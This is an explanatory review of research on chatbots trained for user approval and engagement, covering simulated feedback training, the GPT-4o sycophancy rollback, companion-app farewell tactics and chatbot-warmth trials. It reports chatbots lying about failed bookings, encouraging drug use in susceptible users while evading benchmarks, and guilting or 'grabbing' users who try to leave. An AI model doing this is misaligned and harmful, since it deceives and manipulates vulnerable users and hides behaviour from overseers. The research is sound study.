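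On the belief-based reading of the intent criterion, Chai's system comes close to having a represented aim. Its reward model estimates whether the user will keep talking, and the app uses that estimate to choose a reply. But this aim concerns what the user does next, not what the user wants. Meta's deployed chatbot doesn't use a reward model, so any such aim would have to be in the chatbot's own weights. Unlike the Q-learning table in the political news simulation, a large language model can represent people's tastes and how they might change. Nie and colleagues did not report looking for such an aim.

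On the behaviour-based reading, the chatbot's intent depends on whether training would have produced different replies if talking to it left people's tastes unchanged. There is some reason to expect similar replies, because the training has a short horizon and scores each reply by how people respond to it at the time. Both teams set out to increase engagement, but that is more relevant to the developers' intent than to the chatbot's.

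## Assistants trained on users' approval, in simulation and in GPT-4o

Meta's team kept its thumbs-up predictions out of reinforcement learning partly because they rewarded flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots directly on that kind of approval, with language models playing the users. The chatbots learned to encourage drug use, lie about failed bookings and endorse extreme political views. Because the users were simulated, the experiments show what such training can produce but not how often it does. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on real users' approval when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too agreeable.

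### Training on simulated approval

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeated this cycle:

1. The current chatbot talks with a batch of simulated users.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up, and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
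4. Training makes replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely.

Training stopped when the ratings no longer rose. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, learns from separate examples of good and bad replies. That suits thumbs-up data, because a user normally rates one reply rather than choosing between two. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so training could not reward plans that needed more turns.

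| Setting | What the simulated user does | What raises the rating | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful habit or urge, such as gambling or theft | Support for the urge | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | Asks for a booking, which fails because of a software error | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, cast doubt on the plan, or carry on as if nothing had failed |
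| Advice on actions | Asks whether to try something risky, such as smoking | Having tried it, because the simulation makes the experience pleasant | To leave out the risks, so that more users try it |
| Political questions | Asks a question that reveals a political view | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

Before this training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of its advice on actions. Harmful replies appeared within a few training cycles and became more extreme. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wondered about selling medication from work. The trained chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to keep it unnoticed. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful under the same training.

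### How the chatbot singled out susceptible users

Many people in a therapy conversation would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement, so Williams and colleagues mixed two groups of users. Susceptible users rated the chatbot highly when it supported a harmful wish, while the others rated it highly when it advised against it. The chatbot also received notes about each user, which described susceptible users as gullible or overly dependent on it and the others as independent.

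Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating nearly everyone else appropriately. To see why, suppose susceptible users rate encouragement 9 and a warning 3, while other users rate encouragement 2 and a warning 8. Warning everyone gets an average rating of 7.90, and encouraging everyone gets 2.14. Encouraging only the susceptible users gets 8.02, the highest possible average. That is only 0.12 higher than warning everyone, so a developer watching the average rating would hardly notice the change.

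The chatbot could target susceptible users without being told they were gullible. In another version, the groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to encourage users who liked red but not those who liked blue. In a third version, both groups opened the conversation identically, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type over several turns. It gave harmful replies in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others. Half of the users were susceptible in these versions.

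Standard tests missed most of the harmful behaviour. Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often barely changed, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples during training improved the benchmark scores but did not remove much of the harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. The researchers also had another model discard harmful conversations before each round of training, which helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of making them.

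### What the simulation leaves out

The researchers wrote the susceptible users' approval into the simulation. In the overspending conversations, for example, they told the rating model that a susceptible user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. They told the booking chatbot that users could not see error messages, so it did not have to learn that it could hide them. They acknowledge that it is unrealistic for bookings to fail every time and for risky actions to lead to better ratings.

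In their defence, they argue that a small minority of real users plausibly rewards harmful replies, and that the 2% result shows a small minority can be enough. This supports the claim that the problem could occur on a real platform. It does not show that real ratings are consistent enough for a chatbot to learn from, since simulated users rated every reply and real users rate only some.

The experiments also do not demonstrate a preference shift. Williams and colleagues call the behaviour "feedback gaming", meaning that the chatbot exploits flaws in how people rate it. They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as those to a person's preferences or values. The simulated gambler wants to gamble before the conversation begins, and the researchers did not measure whether the urge was stronger the following week. They tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training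 was too unstable to make the chatbot much more harmful than it was with one or two steps.

### Reasoning traces as evidence of intent

A language model can write out its reasoning before it replies, in what is called a reasoning trace. A trace seems to show what the system is trying to do, which the recommenders in earlier simulations could not state. Williams and colleagues examined traces from a therapy chatbot that they had trained with users of whom 10% were susceptible. Its training had not included written reasoning, but for this test they told it to state its goal privately, ask why it had that goal, and continue until it reached the root of its motivation.

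In one example, a restaurant owner who had stopped taking methamphetamine three days earlier asked whether a small dose would help him through the week. When the notes described him as overly dependent on the therapist, the trace included a plan to validate his beliefs to "keep him coming back to therapy", and the chatbot urged him to take the drug. When the researchers changed only his character traits, making him willing to examine his addiction, the trace listed the dangers of a relapse and the chatbot suggested other ways to cope. In another case, the chatbot's stated motive in the trace was to keep control over the user's life and exploit his vulnerabilities.

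Taken literally, these traces describe aims that the chatbot represents, including one to bring the user back. But openly harmful motives were rare. In nearly all the traces, the chatbot justified harmful advice as good for the user. To see how far this would go, the researchers wrote notes saying that a user had never taken methamphetamine and that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The chatbot still recommended it in 19 of 20 attempts. In most of the traces it dismissed the doctors, and in some it contradicted the notes, including one where it said the doctors predicted death if the user did *not* take the drug. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning" (RL is reinforcement learning). Training had rewarded a certain kind of reply, and the model produced whatever justification led to it.

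This makes the intent criterion hard to apply, because neither sinister nor kind reasoning traces are reliable evidence of intent. The chatbot learned its behaviour without writing any reasoning, so the reasons it wrote later may not have produced it. The chatbot was also instructed to give ever deeper motives, which it may have made up to comply. With milder instructions, its reasons were shallow and vague. The kind traces are no more reliable, since the chatbot still appealed to the user's well-being when the notes ruled that out.

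Writing a reasoning trace can also change what the model does. Without one, the booking chatbot usually pretended that the booking system had worked and made up details. When it had to reason first, it still left out the error but no longer made anything up. Its traces are therefore an imperfect guide to how it behaves without them.

The traces still contain some information, since several mention the user's dependence on the chatbot. The experiment with the restaurant owner confirmed that character traits controlled the reply, but it did so by changing the traits and observing the result, which would have been equally strong evidence without a trace.

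### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

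OpenAI did not publish the weights of these signals, so the following example of how a useful signal can do this uses invented numbers. Suppose an honest reply scores 6 on the main signal and 5 on approval, and a flattering reply scores 4 and 9. The honest reply wins by 5.8 to 5.0 if approval counts for 20% of the total, but the flattering reply wins by 6.0 to 5.6 if approval counts for 40%.

The pre-release checks gave conflicting results. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they did not specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy and did not yet include the company's research on emotional reliance. Despite the testers' impressions, OpenAI released the model because users had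 responded well.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a case in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

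OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The company then announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can block a release even if A/B tests look good.
- Evaluations for sycophancy become part of the release process.
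- Testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates first go to volunteers who agree to give feedback.
- Announcements of updates describe known limitations.

The GPT-4o case resembles the simulation, but it is weaker evidence that training on approval causes flattery, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The A/B test is easier to interpret. It selected for users' approval on top of the training, and it favoured a model that OpenAI judged unacceptable within three days of its release.

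### GPT-4o's retirement and its supporters

Some users became so attached to GPT-4o that they campaigned to keep it. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes the campaign, Keep4o, eight months after OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took questions online, users filled the session with requests to bring the model back. On 7 October, one supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so people could run it themselves.

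Developers can still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, which connects its models to other software, but OpenAI is ending that access too. *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026), from the web-marketing site Digital Matters, listed the original May 2024 version among the models due to close that day. Batista's *Fim de uma era* (2026) later reported that OpenAI had switched off older models on that date. The remaining versions will close on 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026).

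The campaign is evidence that some people strongly want a particular model, but not that training on approval made them want it. The most flattering version was fully available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to explain an attachment that lasted more than a year. People also protest when OpenAI retires other models. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reports similar distress in November 2026 from users who considered GPT-5.6's replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. They may just have preferred a product they knew well. Campaigners are also self-selected, and nobody measured what they wanted before they started using GPT-4o.

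### Experiments with flattering assistants

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The flattering chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

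After one conversation, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot felt more in the right than people who had talked to one that disapproved of their actions, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, and rated themselves 13% more likely to return to the chatbot with similar questions. These stated intentions may not last. Part of each difference may also come from the other chatbot's criticism rather than from flattery. The researchers had no neutral version, because people often read neutral replies as approval.

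In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks. Each week, the researchers asked how inclined they were to seek personal advice from their chatbot and from friends and family.

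People preferred friends and family to the chatbot, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (0.19 SD) when the chatbot was flattering rather than neutral. People with the flattering chatbot also reported being slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with others. The weaker preference for friends and family appeared early and persisted without clearly growing. Over the three weeks, people increasingly felt that the chatbot understood them, especially if it was the flattering one, even though the chatbot kept no memory between sessions.

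The change in whom people want advice from is the closest of these results to a preference shift, but people may only have learned something about the chatbot. Someone who already wanted to feel understood could discover that a chatbot provides this without wanting anything new. Lower satisfaction with other people fits better with a change in standards, but Ibrahim and colleagues treated that outcome as exploratory. The group with no chatbot did not answer the weekly questions about advice, so the advice result compares two kinds of chatbot and does not show the effect of using either one.

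In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with unlabeled chatbots of all three kinds and chose which they would most like to continue with. They chose the flattering one 54.6% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested the common fear that flattery pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30 that included investing money, giving to others and supporting public policies. Participants first stated which way they were leaning, then decided without a chatbot, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more flattering.

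The ordinary chatbot was already flattering, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet users who began with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 SD closer together than people who had no chatbot. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the groups would move apart. The groups probably converged because even a biased adviser provides information, and users who expect flattery discount it. The more flattering chatbot brought people together less, but did not push them detectably further apart than having no chatbot.

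The experiments' results also seem to conflict on whether people want flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again, though this last result was only marginally significant. But Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already flattering chatbot with an even more flattering one, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared flattery with neutrality. People may like some validation but dislike too much. The subject probably matters too, since people discussing a breakup value validation more than people choosing investments do. If so, training on approval would push a chatbot towards the amount of flattery its users like, which could vary by topic and by person.

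### Applying the three criteria to approval

Whether flattering assistants meet the effect criterion depends on the baseline. Compared with a critical chatbot, they leave people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. Compared with a neutral one, they make people slightly more inclined to bring personal problems to a chatbot. Compared with no chatbot, an ordinary flattering assistant moved people's decisions away from their initial leanings and made them more accurate in tasks with a correct answer. None of these experiments followed people for more than three weeks. OpenAI's published accounts contain no measurements of how the April update affected what its users wanted.

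Rewarding a chatbot for users' approval gives it an incentive to say what people like to hear, but the incentive criterion requires that it gain from changing the person. The clearest case in the simulation is the advice on actions, where the chatbot received more reward if the user went on to try the risky thing, and so had an incentive to change what the user did. An incentive to change what people want could come from A/B tests, as at Meta, because OpenAI examines usage patterns in its tests.

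Participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest, which suggests that they did not notice the flattery. However, Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know chatbots flatter people. Someone can know this in general and still not recognize it in a conversation about their own quarrel, so the influence may be partly covert.

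The therapy chatbot's traces are the only direct evidence of a represented aim under the belief-based reading of the intent criterion, and they are unreliable. The chatbot's different treatment of susceptible users might count as intent under the behaviour-based reading, which needs no traces, but the favourite-colour experiment shows that such treatment can come from a learned association. A chatbot that encourages everyone who likes red is responding to a cue, and might continue even if those users stopped rewarding it. Ward and colleagues' test would guarantee a high rating whatever the chatbot wrote and then check whether it still encouraged the harmful behaviour, but nobody ran that test here.

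The answer is clearer if the system includes the training process, because training with users who reward good advice produced good advice. But the process adapts to approval, and it would produce the same flattery if users' wishes never changed, as in the therapy simulation. So even on this reading, there is no evidence of an intent to change what people want. The belief-based reading cannot be applied to the April update, because OpenAI did not publish evidence of what GPT-4o represented internally.

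## Companion apps that press users to stay when they say goodbye

A companion app, a chatbot built around a continuing personal relationship with the user, can gain engagement when the user says goodbye, because it has a chance to respond that it wouldn't have if the user simply closed the app. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that between 11% and 20% of users in several sets of conversations announced that they were leaving. After longer conversations on some apps, more than half did.

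These figures come from a 2025 working paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp. They audited how six apps respond to farewells, then tested the same kinds of reply on people.

### The audit

The researchers used GPT-4o to play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a chatbot and then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies to farewells from each app, and started every conversation afresh so that nothing carried over from the last one. Two of them then sorted the replies by hand and identified six tactics for keeping the user in the conversation:

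| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Offering to show the user a selfie taken that day | 16% |
| Restraint | Grabbing the user's arm and saying "No, you're not going" | 13% |
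| Ignoring the farewell | Carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. The apps differed widely in how often they used any of them:

| App | How the researchers started conversations | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Popular characters shown on the screen | 59% |
| Talkie | Popular characters shown on the screen | 57% |
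| Replika | A new user profile each time | 31% |
| Character.ai | Popular characters shown on the screen | 26.5% |
| Chai | The company's API | 13.5% |
| Flourish | The company's API | 0% |

Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a formal commitment to a social purpose. The researchers included it for contrast and predicted it would not use these tactics. Their widely quoted average of 37% manipulative replies covers only the other five apps. With Flourish included, 374 of the 1,200 replies (31%) were manipulative.

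These rates depend on what counts as manipulation. A friend might say "You're leaving already?" after four messages. GPT-4o also had instructions to keep the conversation going with questions or comments, so its farewells probably seemed abrupt. The two coders almost always agreed, which shows that they applied the categories consistently but doesn't show that every reply in a category was manipulative. Even if all the premature-exit replies were harmless, at least 246 other replies coded as manipulative would remain, about a quarter of the replies from the five commercial apps.

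### Testing the replies on people

In the first experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a chatbot the researchers had built on GPT-4. A pop-up then told them to say goodbye. Jessie replied either with a neutral goodbye that wished them a calm and peaceful day, or with a message based on one of the first five tactics. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten more minutes.

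| Jessie's reply | Further messages from the participant | Seconds before leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.23 | 16 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 |

In the fear-of-missing-out reply, Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say before the participant left. This reply drew nearly 16 times as many messages as the neutral goodbye, but the ratio is so large mainly because few people answered the neutral goodbye. The absolute difference was about three messages and 80 seconds.

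Part of this difference may have little to do with manipulation. The neutral goodbye closed the conversation, while the other replies gave people something to respond to, and anyone who wanted to hear the "one more thing" had to write back. The researchers did not test a friendly reply that left the conversation open, such as a question about the participant's evening, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of pressure from the effect of inviting an answer.

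To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how much curiosity, anger, guilt and expected enjoyment they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. Statistically, curiosity helped explain the hook's effect on messages, words and time. Anger helped explain the extra messages and words for every tactic, but not the extra time, which suggests that angry participants wrote short protests. Guilt and expected enjoyment did not explain any of the effects. But participants gave these ratings after the chat, so arguing with Jessie may have caused some of the anger rather than resulted from it.

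The second experiment gives better evidence about curiosity and enjoyment. A nationally representative US sample of 1,160 people chatted for either five or 15 minutes, then received the hook or the neutral goodbye. After 15 minutes of chat, the hook made people more curious about what came next, with an average of 68 on a 100-point scale compared with 52 without it, but expected enjoyment was about the same, at 57 with the hook and 58 without.

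The hook worked about equally well after five minutes of chatting and after 15, so it does not seem to need an emotional bond. But 15 minutes with an unfamiliar chatbot is weak evidence about relationships that have lasted months, and the researchers acknowledge that tactics based on guilt or obligation might work better in those.

The third experiment examined the risks to companies. Another 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app, in which the chatbot answered a goodbye neutrally or with one of the five tactics. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 for the neutral reply, 60 for pressure to respond, 70 for emotional neglect and 74 for restraint. Premature exit and the hook did not differ detectably from the neutral reply. Their ratings of how likely they would be to criticise the app to others followed the same pattern.

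De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting manipulation when a chatbot uses this kind of hook. In the third experiment, however, readers rated every tactic, including the hook, as more manipulative than the neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the hook to some extent without holding it against the app.

Noticing the manipulation may still give users some protection. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), an abstract for a later talk on the research, adds that curiosity leads to less engagement when users see a reply as deliberately manipulative. Neither this abstract nor the one for an August webinar, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), mentions a journal version of the paper.

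These drawbacks matter when a company uses A/B tests to choose between chatbots. A test lasting a few days could show extra messages from all five tactics and end before annoyed users left. After a longer test of retention, the company might reject restraint and pleading. It would be less likely to reject the hook, which gained the most engagement and did the company no detectable harm.

### Overriding a preference and changing one

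A reply can keep someone in a conversation by making them want to stay, or by getting them to stay even though they still want to leave. Both produce more messages, so engagement figures do not show which happened.

What people write is more informative. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations, 50 for each tactic, in which the participant sent at least one more message after Jessie's reply. In 75.4% of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. The researchers classed 43% of participants as responding politely, 31% as continuing out of curiosity and 15% as reacting negatively. One participant whom Jessie had "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back after 8 p.m. Most of these people seem to have still wanted to leave, even though they stayed briefly.

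Curiosity is harder to classify. Someone who learns there is "one more thing" has a new desire to hear it. They can still want to leave, and the new desire probably ends once the chatbot has answered. The converted users in the simulated feeds, by contrast, kept their new tastes and were easier to engage afterwards. The farewell experiments did not follow participants after the session, so they could not detect a lasting change like that.

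The setting also limits what the 75.4% figure shows. The researchers paid people to take part, and participants said goodbye because a pop-up told them to. Someone who has finished a paid task has a different reason to leave from someone who needs to sleep. Participants also had no long relationship with Jessie, which may have made the tactics less effective than they would be on a real app. But some may have thought the extra conversation was part of the task, which would have made the tactics look more effective. The researchers paid for each extra minute, but did not tell participants this in advance.

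Evidence about people with a real attachment comes from much smaller samples. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. One had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. The farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything", including whether to delete the app.

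Her doubt is closer to a changed preference than anything in the experiments, because it concerned whether to keep the companion at all, not just when to end a conversation. But she was recalling an event from several years earlier, and she may have doubted her decision to leave without forming a new desire to stay. Her account also can't establish how much of the doubt the chatbot's words caused, since many people hesitate when ending something they have enjoyed.

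When another participant tried to break up with a possessive companion on Character.AI, the chatbot threatened to kill itself. The threat frightened her, and she told the researchers she was afraid to try another AI relationship. If her preferences changed, the change made her less likely to use such products. In the third experiment, the neediest and most coercive replies also made readers more inclined to stop using the app.

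### Where the replies come from

De Freitas and colleagues recorded what the chatbots wrote, not how the companies had built them, and they leave open what caused the replies. Training for engagement could produce such replies, but so could imitation of human writing, the characters that chatbots play, or deliberate design.

Chai offers a direct test of the first explanation. Irvine and colleagues trained reward models for Chai to predict whether a user would keep talking. When a user says goodbye, these models should score a reply that tries to prolong the conversation above a polite farewell. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of manipulative replies among the five commercial apps, which counts against inferring the behaviour from the incentive alone.

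But a low rate does not rule out an effect of training. Suppose 3.6% of Chai's drafts pressed the user to stay and the reward model always chose such a draft when there was one. With four drafts to choose from, as in Chai's 2023 system, about 13.5% of replies would press the user, which matches the audit. To detect an effect like this, researchers would need to know how often the chatbot wrote such drafts before selection. Chai may also have changed its method after 2023, and the API the researchers used may not select replies the way the consumer app does.

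Talkie's developer, MiniMax, has also described its training in *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live*. The company says that until mid-2024 it relied heavily on A/B tests of how long users stayed with the app, how long they chatted and how many turns their conversations lasted. Its later automated evaluation penalises replies that lack "hooks" inviting the user to answer. The company found that training directly on raw feedback, including conversation length, could push models towards clickbait and controversial content, so it started to filter these signals.

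Chai and Talkie both used engagement to develop their chatbots, but the audit found rates of 13.5% for Chai and 57% for Talkie. An engagement objective alone therefore predicts little about how a chatbot will respond to a goodbye. The type of engagement also matters. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta chatbot trained partly to write replies that users would mark with a heart emoji. Users often gave hearts at the end of a conversation, and when the researchers gave this signal of approval too much weight, the model began to add closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" A reward for further messages would instead favour delaying the goodbye.

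Engagement training alone also does not easily explain how often each tactic appeared in the audit. If training had fitted the replies closely to what keeps people talking, the most effective tactics should have been the most common. But the two most common tactics, premature exit and emotional neglect, drew the fewest extra messages in the experiment. Fear of missing out was by far the most effective but only the fourth most common. This comparison is rough, because the experiment tested one wording of each tactic on people with no history with the chatbot, but it suggests that effectiveness was not the main influence on the apps' farewells.

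Imitation could explain the more common tactics. Language models learn from human writing, in which people fond of each other are often reluctant to part. The novels in Chai's 2023 training data may contain more dramatic farewells than real life. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had a companion on ChatGPT, whose developer says it does not optimize for time spent. When he mentioned being tired of studying, the chatbot raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once his life improved. A model playing a romantic partner could have learned such a line from stories about insecure lovers, although training on users' approval could also have encouraged it.

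Some characters are written to be clingy. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) found that 63% of popular character descriptions on Character.AI set up an intimate relationship with the user, and 18% included an unhealthy attachment, such as near-obsessive possessiveness. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) describes boyfriend characters that range from supportive to jealous and abusive. The companion that threatened suicide was also created by a user, who based it on a book character with a mental illness.

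The audit used randomly chosen popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, so some of the manipulative replies may have come from characters playing possessive roles as written. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) warns that explicitly toxic characters could inflate measured rates of harm. Its own tests on Character.ai used only two characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend". Using the same few characters throughout makes the results easier to interpret but less representative of what users meet on the app.

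Characters cannot explain all of the results, because Replika offers a single companion instead of a catalogue of characters, and 31% of its replies were still manipulative. Engagement can also affect which characters people meet. An app that promotes the characters users talk to most selects for whatever keeps those users talking. Promotion would then act as an outer loop, even if the company never trained a model on engagement and users wrote every character.

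A company could also cause this behavior deliberately by instructing its chatbot to delay users' departures, but the audit contains no evidence of such an instruction. In WIRED's *Chatbots Play With Your Emotions to Avoid Saying Goodbye*, a Replika spokesperson said that its companion lets users log off easily and encourages them to take breaks. Character.AI said it had not reviewed the study, and the companies behind Chai, Talkie and PolyBuzz did not respond. If Replika's account is accurate, manipulative replies can appear even in a product whose designers meant to avoid them.

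Flourish shows that an app can avoid these tactics. De Freitas and colleagues interpret its results as evidence that a company's design goals influence how its chatbot behaves. But Flourish differs from the other apps in its purpose and business, and may also differ in its model and instructions, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences explains its behavior.

A company could test the explanations by giving a model the same character and instructions before and after engagement training, then comparing how it replies to the same farewells. It could also keep the model fixed and replace a possessive character with a neutral one. It could score the replies with *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in AI assistants, which uses a language model to look for cliffhangers, unfinished topics that give users a reason to return, and language that makes them feel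 guilty for being away.

### The three criteria at the point of farewell

In the experiments, every tactic kept people talking longer than a neutral goodbye did, and most of those who wrote back still wanted to leave. If we judge by what people wanted when they said goodbye, the tactics left them slightly worse off. They usually lost only a minute or so per conversation, and were perhaps irritated, but an app could do this to them every day. Washington State has passed a ban on such replies to minors. Nobody has shown that these tactics make people want a companion more over the long term.

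Unlike changing someone's tastes, delaying a farewell produces more messages almost immediately. Even a chatbot rewarded in training only for the next few messages could learn to do it, without gaining anything from a lasting change in the user. The incentive criterion would flag these tactics if it covered any influence on a person that raises the training score, but not if it required a preference shift. The audit does not include the signals each company used to train its chatbot, so it cannot show which apps had this incentive.

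The intent criterion is equally hard to apply from the replies alone. The chatbot may be playing a character, so even an explicit plea for the user to stay is weak evidence of a represented aim, as the therapy chatbot's reasoning traces were. Researchers could test the behaviour-based reading by guaranteeing that the user would stay whatever the chatbot wrote, making this clear to the chatbot, and checking whether it still pleaded. If it did, an aim to keep the user there would not fully explain the pleading. If it stopped, that would be evidence that it aimed to prolong the conversation, which it could do without aiming to change what the user wants.

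## Whether relationship-style chatbots make people want them more

The farewell experiments lasted a single session, but several randomized trials have followed people for two to four weeks, long enough to see whether using a chatbot changes what they want from it. The most detailed, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship and tracked how much people enjoyed it, how attached they became and whether they wanted more.

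### Liking and wanting

Liking is the pleasure a person gets from an experience, and wanting is the urge to seek it out or continue it. People usually want what they like, but research on addiction has found that they can keep pursuing something they enjoy less and less. Checking a phone every few minutes without enjoying it is a mild example.

Engagement figures measure what people do, which depends more directly on wanting than on liking. People who open an app more often may have found something they value if they also enjoy it more, but if they enjoy it less, the extra use is poor evidence that the change was good for them.

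However, a gap between the two does not prove harm. Kirk and colleagues point out that excitement fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens. Other benefits, such as support or feeling understood, can justify that attachment, so a trial has to measure them too.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues added a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 as it processed text. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, so that adding it made warm, self-disclosing replies more likely and subtracting it made formal, impersonal ones more likely. A multiplier, λ, set the vector's strength, and at λ = 0 the model behaved as usual. Written instructions would have been simpler, but users can often get a chatbot to ignore them.

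The main trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults. Each talked to one of five versions of the chatbot, with λ from −1 to 1, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss emotional topics or debate UK policy, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

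The table compares the versions with positive λ ("warm") with those with negative λ ("cold"), on scales from 0 to 100:

| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Course over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Difference shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Difference stayed stable |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster with warm versions |
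| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in all groups, faster with warm versions |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | Change by style not reported |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only at the start and end |

These results are consistent with a gap between liking and wanting, but the decline in liking was small. Over 20 sessions, engagingness ratings fell by about 3 points for the warm chatbots and rose by nearly 4 for the cold ones, so more than half of the narrowing between them came from higher ratings of the cold chatbots. People still rated the warm ones as more engaging at the end.

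The main measure of wanting was sadness that the conversations were over. It rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, and people can be sad that something is ending without having craved it day to day. The researchers also asked more directly whether participants wished they could talk to the chatbot between sessions. They combined the answers with those to a question about using the chatbot's advice, and warmth made less difference to the resulting reliance score.

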